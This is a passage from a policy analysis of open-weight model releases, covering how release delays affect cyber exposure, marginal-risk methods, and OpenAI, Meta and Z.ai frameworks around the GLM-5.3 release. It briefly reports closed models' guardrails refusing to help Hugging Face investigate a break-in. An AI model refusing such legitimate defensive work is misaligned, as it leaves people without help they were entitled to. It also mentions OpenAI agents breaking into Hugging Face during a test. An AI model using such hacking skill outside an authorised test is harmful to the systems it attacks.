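| 25 months | under 1% | 49% |

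The five-month wait produced by ten actors at 2% removes most of the exposure in the fast field but mainly postpones the harm in the slow one. A web browser that updates itself is closer to the fast field, and a hospital with old equipment is closer to the slow one. Even browser users are still exposed after a fix is written, because GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users had received them.

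Bernardi and colleagues divide preparation into three kinds, which they illustrate with emails that trick employees into giving up their passwords. Avoidance makes the attack harder to attempt, for example by hiding staff names and contact details. Defence makes it less likely to succeed, through training or warning tools. Remedy limits the damage afterwards, for example by placing false documents on a company's servers so that a thief cannot tell which are real. A company can do most of this in months, whereas new laws or replacement equipment for a power grid can take years.

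Preparation may not help much in some fields. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers could use stronger models to find security flaws before weaker models can exploit them, but warn that biotechnology may greatly favour the attacker even when the defender has a better model. In such fields, a delay still gives months without harm, but it does less to reduce the harm that follows.

Releasing an open model a few months sooner can also help defenders. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Hugging Face turned to closed American models for help, but their guardrails kept them from helping, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Hugging Face instead investigated with GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released only in June. If Z.ai had waited until August, Hugging Face would have had to use an older open model such as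 DeepSeek V4-Pro, which had done worse on AISI's hacking tests. It is unknown whether the older model would have been good enough.

### Marginal risk in rules and release decisions

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out the best-known method for comparing an open release with its alternatives. An analyst first names a specific threat, then describes how large the risk already is without open models and what defences exist. The analyst next gathers evidence of how much open models add to that risk, considers how easily society could defend against the addition, and finally states the uncertainties and assumptions. For phishing, for example, the analyst would compare an open model with closed models and with what criminals could already write without AI.

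In its July 2024 report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that there was not enough evidence to justify restricting open weights at that time. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and be ready to act if they grew.

Such comparisons depend heavily on the baseline. If analysts compare each new model with the best one already public, the baseline rises with every release. OpenAI raised this problem of small steps in connection with gpt-oss.

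OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses a fixed baseline for part of its assessment. OpenAI tracks a capability only if, among other criteria, it would allow severe harm that people could not cause with existing tools (for example, those available in 2021). For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives novices meaningful help beyond what they would get from unlimited access to 2021's tools. A model can therefore cross the threshold even if a dozen rivals already offer the same help. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

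Under a separate clause, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when the framework appeared.

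The clause is a limited version of the argument that others will publish a similar model anyway. It takes effect only after an actual release, so a developer cannot use it to justify a release by estimating that ten companies could build an equal model. But if several companies had such clauses, one careless release could still lead them to relax their rules.

In version 2 of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta instead bases its threshold on whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a scenario that could end in catastrophe. Two equally capable models can both contribute substantially, so a rival model does not by itself bring Meta's model below the threshold. Meta also compares each model with similar ones, including other companies', to anticipate its risks and decide which tests it needs.

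The framework treats open release as one of several kinds of deployment, and Meta has to update its published risk report if a model moves from closed to open. In an earlier version, Meta said it would "stop development" of a model whose critical risk it could not reduce. The corresponding sentence in version 2 omits those words and refers only to a table of measures.

Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 is the clearest recent case of a developer delaying weights it meant to publish. Axios reports that Z.ai announced the model on 14 August 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. Selected security partners got access in controlled environments, and maintainers of open-source software could have a GLM model scan their code for flaws. Z.ai said its models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious or critical, including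 some in the Linux kernel. It published the weights on 28 August.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned on 17 August that open models with hacking skills near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* presents the risk as smaller, citing the British and American tests in which Kimi K3 never ran arbitrary code on a target. Those tests are weak evidence about GLM-5.3, because it scored much higher than Kimi K3 on the same benchmark.

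Z.ai's two-week wait gave the security partners a head start, but in the table's fast field a wait that long would have removed only about a sixth of the exposure. Z.ai could probably have waited longer without another developer publishing first. Anthropic and OpenAI had stronger models for building exploits but were keeping them closed, and Kimi K3 was well behind. If the next open model with the same skill was five months away, Z.ai waited only about a tenth of the time it had.

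Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model after publication. The model's Hugging Face page has since shown about 410,000 downloads in a month and 37 compressed versions made by other users. With that many copies in circulation, Z.ai could not have extended the delay even if its partners had asked for more time.
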